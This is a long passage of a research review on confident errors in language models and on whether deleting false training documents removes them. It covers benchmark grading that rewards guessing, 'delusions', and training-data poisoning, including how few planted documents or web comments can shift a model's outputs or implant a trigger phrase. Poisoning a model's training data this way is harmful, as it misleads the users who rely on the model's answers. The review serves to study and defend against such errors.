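This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the stated threshold. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, errors cost 3 points | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
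| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | No difference |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | Decline |
| 1 in 365 (a guessed birthday) | 0.003 | −2.99 | Decline |

Kalai and colleagues want to add this rule to the main benchmarks developers already use. They argue that a new test for hallucination would do little if all the others went on rewarding guesses.

The 2025 paper supports the argument with a short proof and the survey of benchmarks, but no training experiment. The argument is also better at explaining why models answer than why they sound sure. A grader that checks only the date would give "probably 3 July" the same mark as "3 July", so right-or-wrong grading does not necessarily penalize hedging.

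*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some confident errors depend on whether the model has an acceptable way to decline. The researchers repeated questions that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings. For 62% of the errors, at least one version produced the right answer. For another 36%, the model was wrong every time and never expressed doubt.

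The researchers then added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The share of errors that were always wrong and always confident fell from 36% to 4%, while the share that were always wrong but sometimes expressed with doubt rose from 2% to 32%. A single expression of doubt among all the versions was enough to move an error from the first group to the second. The models could therefore express doubt about most of these questions, but they may not have done so reliably.

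### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

The 62% figure also suggests that many errors don't come from missing knowledge, although the test is lenient. A lucky guess on one version of a question would count, and for a typical question in this group, fewer than one in five rewordings produced the right answer.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *HACK*. They counted a model as knowing an answer only if it was right in all six attempts at a question. They then asked the questions each model knew in a different setting, such as a hesitant request for help or an instruction to be accurate. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 3% to 14% of these questions incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, which the answer key counts as correct. When told to be truthful and "meticulously accurate", it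 answered "Arctic fox".

To find out how certain the models were, the researchers used three measures:

- the probability of the first word or word piece of the answer
- the gap between that probability and the next highest
- how much the meaning varied across repeated answers

The threshold for each measure was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, measure and question set, 9% to 43% of the errors fell on the certain side of the threshold. These errors were uncommon to begin with, so the confident ones probably affect at most a few per cent of the questions a model knows.

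Models' confident errors don't look random. On one question set, with certainty measured by probability, the confident errors from any two kinds of prompt overlapped by 26% to 41% on average, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 14% for equally large random samples of errors.

Certainty was also higher after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. About 20% of the original Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 became less calibrated after reinforcement learning, and suggests that post-training can add certainty to errors without adding false documents.

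Searching for a false document would be the wrong response to these errors, because the model can already produce the correct answer. But the study provides little evidence about false beliefs learned from the corpus, because it excludes questions the model consistently gets wrong, which is where a learned falsehood would usually appear. An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), explicitly left errors of that kind to future work.

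### When repetition creates certainty

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) did include errors of that kind in *Delusions of Large Language Models*. They take the term "delusion" from psychiatry but define it purely statistically, as an error in which the model's confidence is higher than its average confidence in its correct answers.

The frequency of delusions depends heavily on how confidence is measured. On one set of trivia questions, delusions made up 20% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors when the researchers measured confidence by agreement between repeated answers, and 69% when they used one way of asking the model how confident it was. Models therefore often state high confidence in answers they don't give consistently.

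Delusions were harder to prevent than other errors. When a prompt told Llama to say "I don't know" if it had no information, it declined 4% of the questions that had produced delusions and 19% of those that had produced other errors. With the strictest of six prompts, it declined 40% and 70%, respectively. Models were also more likely to stand by a delusion than another error when asked to reconsider. A gap between delusions and other errors remained after the researchers fine-tuned the models to answer "I don't know" to questions they had got wrong.

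To study what causes delusions, the researchers fine-tuned a model on questions about invented entities and replaced some of the correct answers with false ones. In some runs, all the false answers to a question were the same, while in others most differed. Identical false answers produced more delusions as their share of the data grew. Delusions increased more slowly when the false answers varied, and they became less common in the most varied data.

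When many pages repeat a falsehood in the same form, a model can learn from them both the false claim and a high probability for it. This applies mainly to the model's internal probability. The tone of its answer and any confidence it states as a number also depend on habits that it could learn from unrelated text and from post-training.

### What deletion could leave behind

Suppose a developer deletes all 51 pages that assert the forger story and retrains the model. If repetition had made the model certain of the story, the model should now assign it a lower probability. But the model may now have no information about who designed the bridge, and it may still tend to answer every question in an assured tone. It could then name the wrong Victorian engineer and sound just as sure.

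Even this could be an improvement. The new answer would be a guess, so it would probably vary between attempts. A system that samples several answers and withholds those that disagree could catch the guess, but would have missed the forger story. Users would benefit only if the developer ran such a check or also trained the model to abstain.

A second experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which every training answer was correct, comes closest to testing this. After fine-tuning on 30,271 questions about invented entities, their model still had 206 delusions. On average, each delusion had 27 similar questions in the training data whose shared answer was close to the false one, so true answers to similar questions may have interfered with learning. The researchers removed training examples that resembled the delusions or had the same answer, then trained again on the remaining 23,507.

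| | All the data | Without the similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| Delusions as a share of wrong answers | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Delusions as a share of all answers | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Both the errors and the confidence in them fell, which is encouraging for the idea of removing training examples. However, the deleted examples were true, so the experiment did not test whether removing falsehoods helps. The researchers report no comparison with a random deletion of the same size. The 206 delusions were also answers to training questions, so if the second score covered only the remaining questions, part of the improvement could come from dropping the hard ones.

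Jiao and colleagues deleted planted falsehoods and retrained the model, but their results don't show how confident it was in its new answers. To test this directly, researchers could delete false documents, retrain the model, and sort its new answers into true statements, abstentions and different falsehoods, recording the model's stated confidence and internal probability for each. They could then compare the results with those of a model retrained after a random deletion.

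## How much false text does it take to change what a model says?

A developer who searches for pages about the Tarrow Bridge forger will probably miss some of them. Whether this matters depends on how much false text remains in the training data. Suppose the developer finds and removes 46 of the 51 false pages. If a model needs about 30 pages to learn the story, the remaining five won't teach it. If five pages are enough, the retrained model may name the forger just as before.

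Researchers measure how the amount of false text affects a model by adding false text to training data and comparing the result with a model trained without it. Because they know exactly what they added, these experiments are better evidence of cause than a text search or an influence score. Comparing large and small amounts also gives an idea of what a developer could gain by removing most, but not all, of the false text.

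### Small shares of the pretraining data

Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Even a small amount could produce models that put patients at risk, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from AHRQ, a US government health agency. Clinicians reviewed passages the models wrote, and Tian and Rizoiu note in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) that this review was blinded, so the clinicians' expectations of each model could not affect their ratings.

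A trade-press article on the study, *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, argues that conventional benchmarks aren't a sufficient check. It recommends comparing models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that records facts as links, for example between a drug and the disease it treats. This doesn't require access to the training data, and it could catch fabrications as well as learned falsehoods, but it only works for claims about subjects the database covers.

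*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures. It first estimates how much text from public comment sections could end up in a training corpus. Of 181,857 crawled web pages, 3.4% had comments. In simulations, about 72% of inserted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. Together, these shares imply that inserted comments could reach the corpus through 0.13% of crawled pages. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus whose filters the study used.

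The 0.13% is a share of pages, and a comment is usually a small part of a page. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, so if a typical page has 1,000 words, one comment on each of those pages would make up about 0.005% of the text. Even this assumes that someone posted on every page that has comments.

To test such doses, the researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short passages that favoured a chosen company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then gave each model pairs of new sentences that differed only in which company they favoured, and measured how often it assigned a higher probability to the sentence favouring the chosen company. Models trained without the passages did so 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the passages added, before and after instruction tuning on data that contained none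 of them.

| Share of pretraining text | 65 million, before | 65 million, after | 1.3 billion, before | 1.3 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

For the larger model before tuning, a dose of planted text 100 times smaller still had 59% of the effect. A developer who removed 99% of the planted text and retrained the model would therefore still see more than half of the effect. For the smallest model, the same reduction would leave about 16%.

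Instruction tuning removed much of the remaining effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. At the lowest dose, the largest model kept about 20%. The effects left after tuning are only a few points, and with 20 test pairs for each pair of companies, some could be due to chance. Some of the drop may also come from a change in format, because the researchers tested the untuned models in the format of the planted passages and the tuned ones in a chat format.

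A preference between two companies is also different from a false belief. A model could favour Boeing in such a test without stating a falsehood about Airbus, and instruction tuning may weaken a slight preference more easily than a specific claim.

### Share or number?

In a corpus of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is 10 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred documents could teach models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to respond abnormally to a special phrase, and that the effect depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data.

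Graf and colleagues' results fit this pattern when doses are measured by the amount of planted text rather than its share of the training data. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a larger model saw more planted text at the same share.

| Planted text | Model | Share of training text | Effect before tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 tokens | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 |
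| 284,000 tokens | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 2.6 million tokens | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 |
| 2.8 million tokens | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 |

Similar amounts of planted text had similar effects, although the larger model was trained on about 11 times as much other text. If false claims behave the same way, adding good text on other subjects won't reduce their effect. A developer would have to count the remaining copies of a falsehood, because even a tiny share of a large corpus could be enough to change what the model says.

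### When the model has also seen the truth

For most popular falsehoods, a model's training text also contains the correct answer. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied such cases by continuing to train Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on facts the models had probably seen many times. They paired each correct answer with a plausible false one, such as "ball" instead of "puck" for the object that hockey players hit. They wrote both versions in several styles, including news reports and forum posts, and varied the share of the added text that was false.

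With 10% false text, the models gave the false answer to 5–9% of questions. With 50%, they gave it to 27–33%. With 90% or more, every model gave it to over 55%, and the largest model peaked at about 64%. (The abstract gives the figure of over 55% for 50% to 100% false text, but the detailed results show it only from 90%.) The share of answers that matched neither version usually stayed between 25% and 35%, so the extra false text mostly replaced correct answers with false ones and did not make the models less decisive.

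These shares can't be compared with those of Graf and colleagues. The added text covered only the test facts, so 10% false text meant about one false version for every nine true ones. Text about any one fact is a tiny fraction of a web corpus. The added text also came at the end of training, when it may have more influence than the same text spread through pretraining.

On individual questions, a model tended to prefer the correct answer for many training steps, then switch to the false one within a few. When all the added text was false, answers visibly shifted after about 1,000 of the 12,000 steps. If the same kind of threshold applies to the number of false documents, removing half of them could eliminate one falsehood and leave another intact. The average over many questions would still change gradually, because thresholds differ between facts.

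The new errors mostly left scores on TruthfulQA and on a test of helpful and harmless behaviour unchanged, although scores on a test of common sense fell sharply. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, so it could hardly detect a new error about hockey. A developer who wants to know whether removal worked has to test the model on the specific claim.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports a related experiment in which each run started from the same saved model and differed only in how often training linked each of two candidate answers to a key term. In all nine runs, the model's preference moved towards the answer that was linked more often. But the effect was about ten times as strong in a Ministral model as in a Llama model, so an amount of false text that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

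Plausibility also affects how much a given amount of false text changes what a model says. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used generated documents to teach Llama 3.3 70B false claims, one at a time. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 documents and the same number of ordinary web pages. The documents described a world in which the claim was true and included supporting details. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F used the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven.

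Even this dose did not always produce a stable belief when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Because the model did not assert the law consistently, this is not a false belief by the definition used here.

These results don't establish a minimum amount of false text. Tian and Rizoiu saw effects with 1,000 statements for each false capital city, and with only 100 passages in a separate experiment on misleading bushfire posts. Slocum and colleagues looked for a claim to survive challenges and influence other tasks, which is a stricter test than whether a model prefers one of two answers.

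### False text in the prompt

A single copy of a false text can be enough to change a model's answer if the model reads it while answering. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six combinations of language models and systems that gather documents before drawing a conclusion. None reached the false conclusions before the researchers added misleading documents. Adding one raised the average rate of false conclusions to 54.7%, and adding five raised it only to 58.3%.

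The effect also depends on how the model processes text. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared two families of models trained on the same corpus. Pythia models use attention, which can draw on any earlier word in the text, while Mamba models keep a running summary that they update with each word.

The researchers placed a false statement, such as one naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, among true statements about other subjects, then asked about the fact. At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the falsehood on 650 of 666 items and Mamba on 566. The gap was much wider at 1.4 billion parameters. In texts of 31 lines, Pythia repeated 96% of the falsehoods and Mamba 29%. When Mamba did not repeat the falsehood, it usually gave the answer it would have given without the text.

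Pythia's behaviour may not have been a mistake, because each prompt included worked examples with instructions to answer only from the text. A model that named Sydney was following those instructions. Mamba often did not follow them, which happened to make more of its answers true.

The study shows that two models with the same training data can differ in how often they repeat a falsehood from the prompt. It does not show that architecture changes how much false training text it takes to alter a model's answers. Without a text to consult, the two largest models each answered only 3 of 200 SimpleQA questions correctly, and they gave false answers to 182 of the same questions. Both did so badly that the test could have missed a difference in what they had learned.

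The main experiments differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Dose | Model size (parameters) | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | 0.001% to 0.1% of pretraining text | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Preference for one of two companies | Up 3 to 21 points before instruction tuning, 1 to 7 after |
| Churina and colleagues | 10% to 100% of text added after pretraining | 0.5 to 7 billion | False answers to factual questions | 5–9% at the lowest dose, up to 64% at the highest |
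| Slocum and colleagues | 40,000 documents per claim | 70 billion | Agreement with a false claim across tasks and challenges | Often high for plausible claims, unreliable for absurd ones |
| Sadi and colleagues | One false statement in the prompt | 130 million to 2.8 billion | Repetition of the statement | 98% for Pythia and 85% for Mamba at 2.8 billion |

### Planted falsehoods and real misconceptions

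A planted falsehood usually gives the same false answer in every document, and the added text may contain nothing that contradicts it. Real misconceptions can also be uniform. For example, pages about broken mirrors nearly always say that breaking one brings seven years of bad luck. But a web corpus also contains pages that deny the myth, which could change how much false text a model needs to learn it.

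In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on a mix of right and wrong answers, mostly to mathematics problems. The study shows why it matters whether the wrong answers agree. Suppose half the pages about someone's birthday give the right date, and the other half are divided equally among ten wrong dates. A model that reproduces these frequencies will give the right date a probability of 50% and each wrong date 5%. If the wrong pages all give the same date, the right and wrong dates will each have a probability of 50%.

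Krestnikov compared the probability of the right solution with the total for all the wrong ones. When right and wrong solutions were equally common in the training data, a model that only reproduced frequencies would have given the right one 50%. If the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, a modest advantage. If the errors all followed one false rule, the right solution usually had no advantage at any model size, although one type of false rule was an exception.

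The model then favored the more common rule. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, in 90%. The models were small and the problems artificial, but the results suggest that a consistent falsehood can influence a model about as much as an equal amount of correct text.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) gives some indirect evidence about real subjects on which sources differ. The study compared how often two accounts of the same matter appeared on the web with how fully models recalled them. Models were more likely to mention both accounts when the less common one appeared more often. This suggests that the less common account can still influence an answer. However, both accounts were accurate and the study measured only a correlation, so it does not show that adding refutations would make a model doubt a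 myth.

Real falsehoods may also be less evenly spread than planted ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) used news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. If unreliable statements cluster in this way, a model could learn which kinds of page contain more of them and give those pages less weight when it answers a factual question. The evidence is thin, because an event can be labelled false when the article correctly reports that it did not happen.

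None of the studies in the table above tested a misconception that the training data naturally both repeated and refuted. Churina and colleagues came closest by controlling the balance between true and false versions. But their true versions just gave the right answer, whereas a debunking usually repeats the myth as well.

If the balance between the false and true accounts matters most, removal has to be most thorough for obscure falsehoods that nobody has corrected. With no debunkings in the corpus, the five pages that a search missed would be the only account of who designed the Tarrow Bridge, though it is uncertain whether a model could learn anything from five pages.

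If the developer deleted 46 of the 51 false pages and kept all ten debunkings, false pages would fall from 84% of the original 61 pages to 33% of the remaining 15, which might be enough for the model to give the true account. But six of the debunkings quote the model's exact sentence. If the same search deleted those too, the remaining false pages would outnumber the debunkings by five to four.

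## Does leaving the source documents out of training reduce the falsehood?

Experiments mostly show that a model states fewer falsehoods when false text is left out of its training data. However, models still make many claims even when the documents that state them are removed, and when a falsehood does disappear, the model often gives another wrong answer instead. These experiments use counterfactual retraining, which here means comparing a model trained on the original data with one trained without certain documents.

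### Ruling out chance and side effects

Suppose a developer retrains a model without the 51 pages about the Tarrow Bridge forger, and the new model no longer names the forger. The deletion may be the reason, but a model retrained with those pages might also have answered differently.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated short stretches of two OLMo 2 models' training. They found that the results differed between runs even when the runs started from the same saved model and used the same documents in the same order, and they attribute the differences to how training splits the work across many processors.

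Identical reruns correctly answered only 78% to 90% of a set of multiple-choice questions that the original run had just learned to answer. They also correctly answered 12% to 21% of a set that the original run still got wrong but would learn soon afterwards. Some wrong answers therefore disappear on retraining even when the data hasn't changed. Answers probably shift more easily early in training than in a finished model, but the problem affects any experiment that selects questions by how one model answered them, including the deletion tests of Jiao and colleagues. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also warns that random variation in training makes retraining an unreliable standard for judging tracing methods.

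A deletion can also change the model in general. A model that loses a tenth of its training text might get worse at everything, including repeating what it has read. Researchers can check for this with control questions, which concern facts whose documents they have left alone. The effect of the removal is then

effect = change on targeted questions − change on control questions

Both changes are differences from reruns on the original data, averaged over several runs.

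In an invented example, a model gives false answers to 100 targeted questions. When the model is retrained, it repeats an average of 85 of these answers with the original data and 45 without the suspect documents. Of the 55 answers that are not repeated after the deletion, 40 are therefore due to the deletion and 15 to chance. If the deletion also reduces repeated answers on 100 control questions from 85 to 80, subtracting that fall of 5 leaves an effect of 35 specific to the deleted documents.

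The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capital cities, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 4.4 points. The score of a matching model trained on true statements fell almost as much, leaving a gap of 0.3 points between the two models.

### Removing 30% of a corpus

An early retraining experiment removed far more text than a developer would want to lose. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted a document as relevant to a trivia question if it mentioned both the question's main entity and the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence was relevant.

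The researchers grouped questions by the number of relevant documents in C4 (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and sampled 100 from each group. They removed every document relevant to the sampled questions, which was about 30% of C4. They then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest and compared it with one trained on all of C4.

Removing the relevant documents made little difference on questions that had few of them, which both models answered poorly. On questions with many relevant documents, the model trained without them did much worse. A popular myth might therefore also depend on the pages that repeat it, even if there are many.

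The matching method was crude, though. When the researchers read one matched document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some useful information. The remaining 40% had apparently matched only because both names appeared in the text.

The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. To allow for this, the researchers looked only at questions whose documents they had removed. But without control questions, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the shorter training. Each model also had only one run.

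### Replacing documents in OLMo 2

Nadkarni and colleagues avoided several of these problems by replacing documents instead of deleting them. They looked for facts that a model first got right at a particular checkpoint and kept getting right afterwards. They then searched the text the model had trained on just before that checkpoint, swapped the matching documents for unrelated ones, and repeated that stretch of training. More than 96% of the substitutes were the same length as the originals, so the amount of training barely changed.

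The first test used 12 kinds of fact, such as who makes a product or where a place is. The model had to pick the right answer from a list, for example Google as the maker of Picasa. The researchers used versions of OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and ran each condition five times.

Replacing every document that mentioned both of a targeted fact's entities changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the training documents, depending on the model and the stretch of training. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always picks the most common answer for that kind of fact.

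The researchers then replaced every document that mentioned either entity (17.3% to 43.7% of the documents). This completely suppressed learning of the targeted facts. Accuracy on the control questions changed very little, so the loss was specific to those facts.

The model must therefore have learned partly from documents that did not mention both entities, or from earlier training text. It may have combined several documents, or recognised entities that the search missed because they appeared under other names. Sindlinger and colleagues saw a similar pattern when a model still reproduced 398 of 659 facts after they removed the sentences that stated them.

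This is discouraging for a developer who wants to delete only the pages that state a falsehood. To block the forger story as thoroughly as these facts were blocked, the developer might have to delete every page that mentions either the bridge or the forger, including accurate pages about the bridge's tolls.

Exam questions rarely concern a single pair of entities, so the researchers used BM25 and, separately, an embedding method to find documents for them. They replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each question, which came to between 3.5% and 21.3% of all documents. The table shows accuracy on the selected questions, averaged over three runs.

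| Model and exam | Rerun on original data | BM25 results replaced | Embedding results replaced | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1 billion, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7 billion, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7 billion, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
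| 7 billion, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

In every row, replacing BM25's results had a bigger effect than replacing the embedding method's. In the 7-billion-parameter model, replacing BM25's results cut accuracy on the MMLU questions from 84.8% to 46.8%. Even so, accuracy stayed well above the values in the last column.

Part of the reason may be that the searches found the wrong documents. In samples of the highest-ranked documents, GPT-5 judged that only 9.8% to 61.3% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the exam and the method. Many replacements therefore removed text that was on the right topic but did not give the answer, and documents that did give it may have ranked too low to be replaced.

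The researchers also tried the reverse, moving relevant documents earlier in training. When they used BM25 to choose the documents, the larger model's accuracy on MMLU questions it had not yet learned rose from 13.6% to 53.7%. This gain makes it unlikely that the losses were only a side effect of disturbing the data.

All these facts were true. The experiments covered only short stretches near the start of training, 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger. The researchers removed nothing from the text before those stretches, and did not continue training to see whether the models learned the facts later. A model that missed a fact at step 2,150 might well learn it from later documents, so the results measure how far removal delays learning rather than whether it prevents it.

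### When the false documents are already known

Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for a range of offences, and had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers continued training a small Qwen model on 256,000 tokens of text. The appendix gives the model's size as 1.5 billion parameters, although the main text names a newer Qwen version. In one condition, 100 passages from the false posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. Another condition included corrected versions of the same posts, and a third included neutral text instead. Each condition had three runs.

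The neutral condition shows what perfect removal would achieve, because its models were trained on the same background text without the posts. The researchers did no tracing because they already knew which passages were false.

Each model answered 12 requests, such as one for a short news brief about the fires. Two people then labelled the claims in each answer without knowing which model had written it. Of the 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 15 contained the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. The count varied between the three runs on false posts (5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers), but no other run had more than one.

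Thirteen of these 15 claims came in response to requests that did not mention arson. In another run with 25 false passages instead of 100, 6 of 12 answers contained claims of arrests, compared with 5 of 12 in the matching run with 100. If that single run is typical, removing three-quarters of the false passages would not have made claims of arrests less frequent.

Only 7 of the 15 false answers repeated 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests, which suggests that the models had learned the story without reliably learning its number. To separate the story from the number, the researchers wrote new passages that combined either number with either legal description. They trained three models on each combination and asked each model four questions.

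| What the passages said | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people charged | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The arrest claim came entirely from the wording about arrests, even when the number beside it was correct. The number 183 came only from passages that contained it. The exact rates are uncertain because each row has only 12 answers, but the contrast between the two kinds of wording appeared in all three sets of runs.

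This is a problem for tracing by exact text. If a model generates the claim that 13 people were arrested for arson, a search for the whole sentence would find none of the posts, because none of them contains that number. In the first experiment, a search for "183" would also return the accurate passages, included in every condition, about 183 people who had faced legal action. In the second, it would miss the passages about 24 arrests, which were just as effective at instilling the false claim. A developer would do better to search for passages linking arrests to arson, without specifying a number.

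### When tracing chooses the documents

Tracing has guided deletion more successfully in fine-tuning data, where errors are easier to isolate. In an early example, *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto trained BART, a small language model, to summarise *New York Times* articles. In 18% of its summaries, the model named a person who did not appear in the article. Many of the human-written summaries in the training data had the same fault, so the model could have learned the error from them.

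The researchers corrected 20 of the faulty summaries by hand. They trained one copy of the model for a few more steps on the faulty versions and another copy for a few more steps on the corrected ones. They then scored each training example by how much worse the second copy was than the first at predicting it. An example with a high score had probably encouraged the errors. The researchers used the 500 highest-scoring and 500 lowest-scoring examples to train a classifier to recognise such examples, then removed the ones it identified and retrained the model.

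| How the researchers chose examples to remove | Number removed | Summaries with an unsupported name |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.1% |
| Automatic check for unsupported names | 23,000 | 7.1% |
| BM25 | 50,000 | 14.8% |
| Comparison of internal representations | 50,000 | 14.3% |
| TracIn, a gradient method | 50,000 | 17.9% |
| The new method | 20,000 | 11.9% |
| The new method | 50,000 | 5.2% |

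TracIn barely helped, although it removed as many examples as the best method. TracIn selects examples that make the wrong output more likely, but many of those may also make the right output more likely. The new method selects examples that favour the wrong output over the right one. In a separate test with planted errors, the new method was far less accurate without this comparison.

The best result required removing at least 27,000 examples that the automatic check had not flagged, although some contained errors the check had missed. The summaries also became slightly less similar to human-written ones. On a second dataset, of restaurant descriptions, the same method cut the error rate from 6.1% to 2.8%.

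These experiments concerned a tendency to add unsupported details, which is easier to trace than a single false belief because thousands of training examples show it. The test checked only whether the article contained a name, so an unsupported name might still be correct.

The documents whose removal matters most may not be those that state the claim. In a test on true facts, Jiao and colleagues gave each fact ten supporting examples. BM25 was far better than LESS, a gradient method, at finding them. But after the researchers removed BM25's ten highest-ranked examples and retrained Llama-3.1-8B, the model still got 39% of the facts right, compared with 29% when they removed LESS's top ten instead. The difference is modest, and the table again includes no results for random deletions.

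Deletion has worked less well when the target is a general behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find fine-tuning examples that discouraged four open models from abstaining. In one example, a user asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response compared them confidently. Deleting such examples should have made the models abstain more often on unanswerable questions.

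The researchers used influence scores to choose 2.5% of the fine-tuning data to change, kept the order of the examples fixed, and compared the results with those from changing randomly chosen examples. Deleting the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. But when the researchers kept the questions and replaced the responses with abstentions, all four models abstained more often, and the effect was larger than when they rewrote random examples. The influence scores had therefore identified useful examples, but deleting those examples didn't show the models what to do instead.

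Another possibility is to remove only the false claims from each document. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) does this with fine-tuning data, filtering out incorrect claims and merging the rest into a new training set.

None of these experiments combined tracing with the removal of real misinformation from pretraining data. The bushfire study involved real misinformation but did not use tracing. The summarisation study used tracing, but for errors copied from fine-tuning examples.

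### What takes the falsehood's place

Many of the experiments above record only whether the model still gave the targeted answer, not whether a true answer, an abstention or another falsehood replaced it. Jiao and colleagues provide more detail by comparing models fine-tuned with and without examples about their 20 pairs of swapped entities. The models fine-tuned without these examples appear to have seen neither the correct nor the falsified ones.

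| Model | Fine-tuning data | Planted false answer | Correct answer | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | With the examples | 9% | 29% | 62% |
| | Without them | 2% | 24% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | With the examples | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| | Without them | 1% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With the examples | 44% | 37% | 19% |
| | Without them | 2% | 86% | 13% |

The planted answer almost disappeared in all three models, but only the largest became more accurate. It had probably learned most of the correct answers during pretraining, and gave them once nothing contradicted them. The two smaller models gave fewer correct answers than before, and more of their responses fell under "anything else". The researchers counted only exact matches, so this category could include abstentions and correct answers worded differently, but much of it is probably false. If almost all of it is false,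 the overall error rate rose for the two smaller models, perhaps partly because they were no longer trained on the correct examples.

The bushfire models show the same problem with real misinformation. When asked for a news brief, two of the three models trained on neutral text wrote that fire activity or danger had been low or moderate, and the third wrote that 13 people had been rescued from their homes. All three stated these invented details without hedging, yet they would pass a test for the original falsehood because none of them mentioned arson arrests.

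When Tian and Rizoiu asked directly how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, no model gave the right answer, 24, at the end of training. They checked whether each reply fell on the correct side of two thresholds, 50 and 100. Replies were on the wrong side in 86 of 96 checks after training on the false posts, 68 of 96 after neutral text and 48 of 96 after corrected posts. Leaving out the false posts removed most of the arrest claims but few of the numerical errors, and replacing them with corrections prevented more of those errors. After corrected posts, though, 18 of 36 open-ended answers gave a wrong number of charges, often 14, compared with 2 of 36 after neutral text. Models trained on the corrections mentioned the charges more often, so they had more chances to get the number wrong.

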